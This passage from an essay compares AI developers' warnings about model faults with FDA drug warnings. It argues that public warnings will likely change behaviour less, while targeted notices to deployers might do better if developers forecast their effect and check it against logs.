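General-purpose AI models also have no fixed list of uses. An antibiotic treats a limited number of conditions, so the FDA could name three infections for which doctors should avoid fluoroquinolones. An AI developer may warn about scanned charts and never learn that a shipping company uses the same feature to read the weights of dangerous cargo. A warning about the underlying fault, such as "loses decimal points in scanned text", would cover both uses, but readers would have to recognise that it applies to them.

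Finally, AI systems change, whereas the studies of rosiglitazone covered a tablet that stayed the same for years. An AI warning may be out of date before anyone has measured its effect, and customers who have seen several warnings go out of date may start ignoring new ones.

All this makes a fairly strong case that AI warnings will change behavior less than drug warnings do. The average drug warning changed prescribing by about 6%, and it was backed by a regulator and a trained profession. An AI warning usually has neither, and it competes for attention with dozens of other notices on the same screen.

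The case that AI warnings could do better than drug warnings depends on what developers can do that drug companies can't. A developer can limit a warning to the accounts that sent scanned images last week and offer a tested substitute that takes one line of code to adopt. It can also put the warning next to the dose itself, measure the response within days and rewrite the text if nothing changes. One engineer who acts on the warning can protect thousands of people.

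The pessimistic case seems right for warnings to the public and for edits to model cards, where developers use none of these advantages. The optimistic case is stronger for direct notices to deployers, though still untested. A developer could test it with little effort by writing down a forecast with a range before each notice and comparing it with the logs three months later. After a dozen notices, it would have figures from its own customers and could use those instead of figures from asthma patients.
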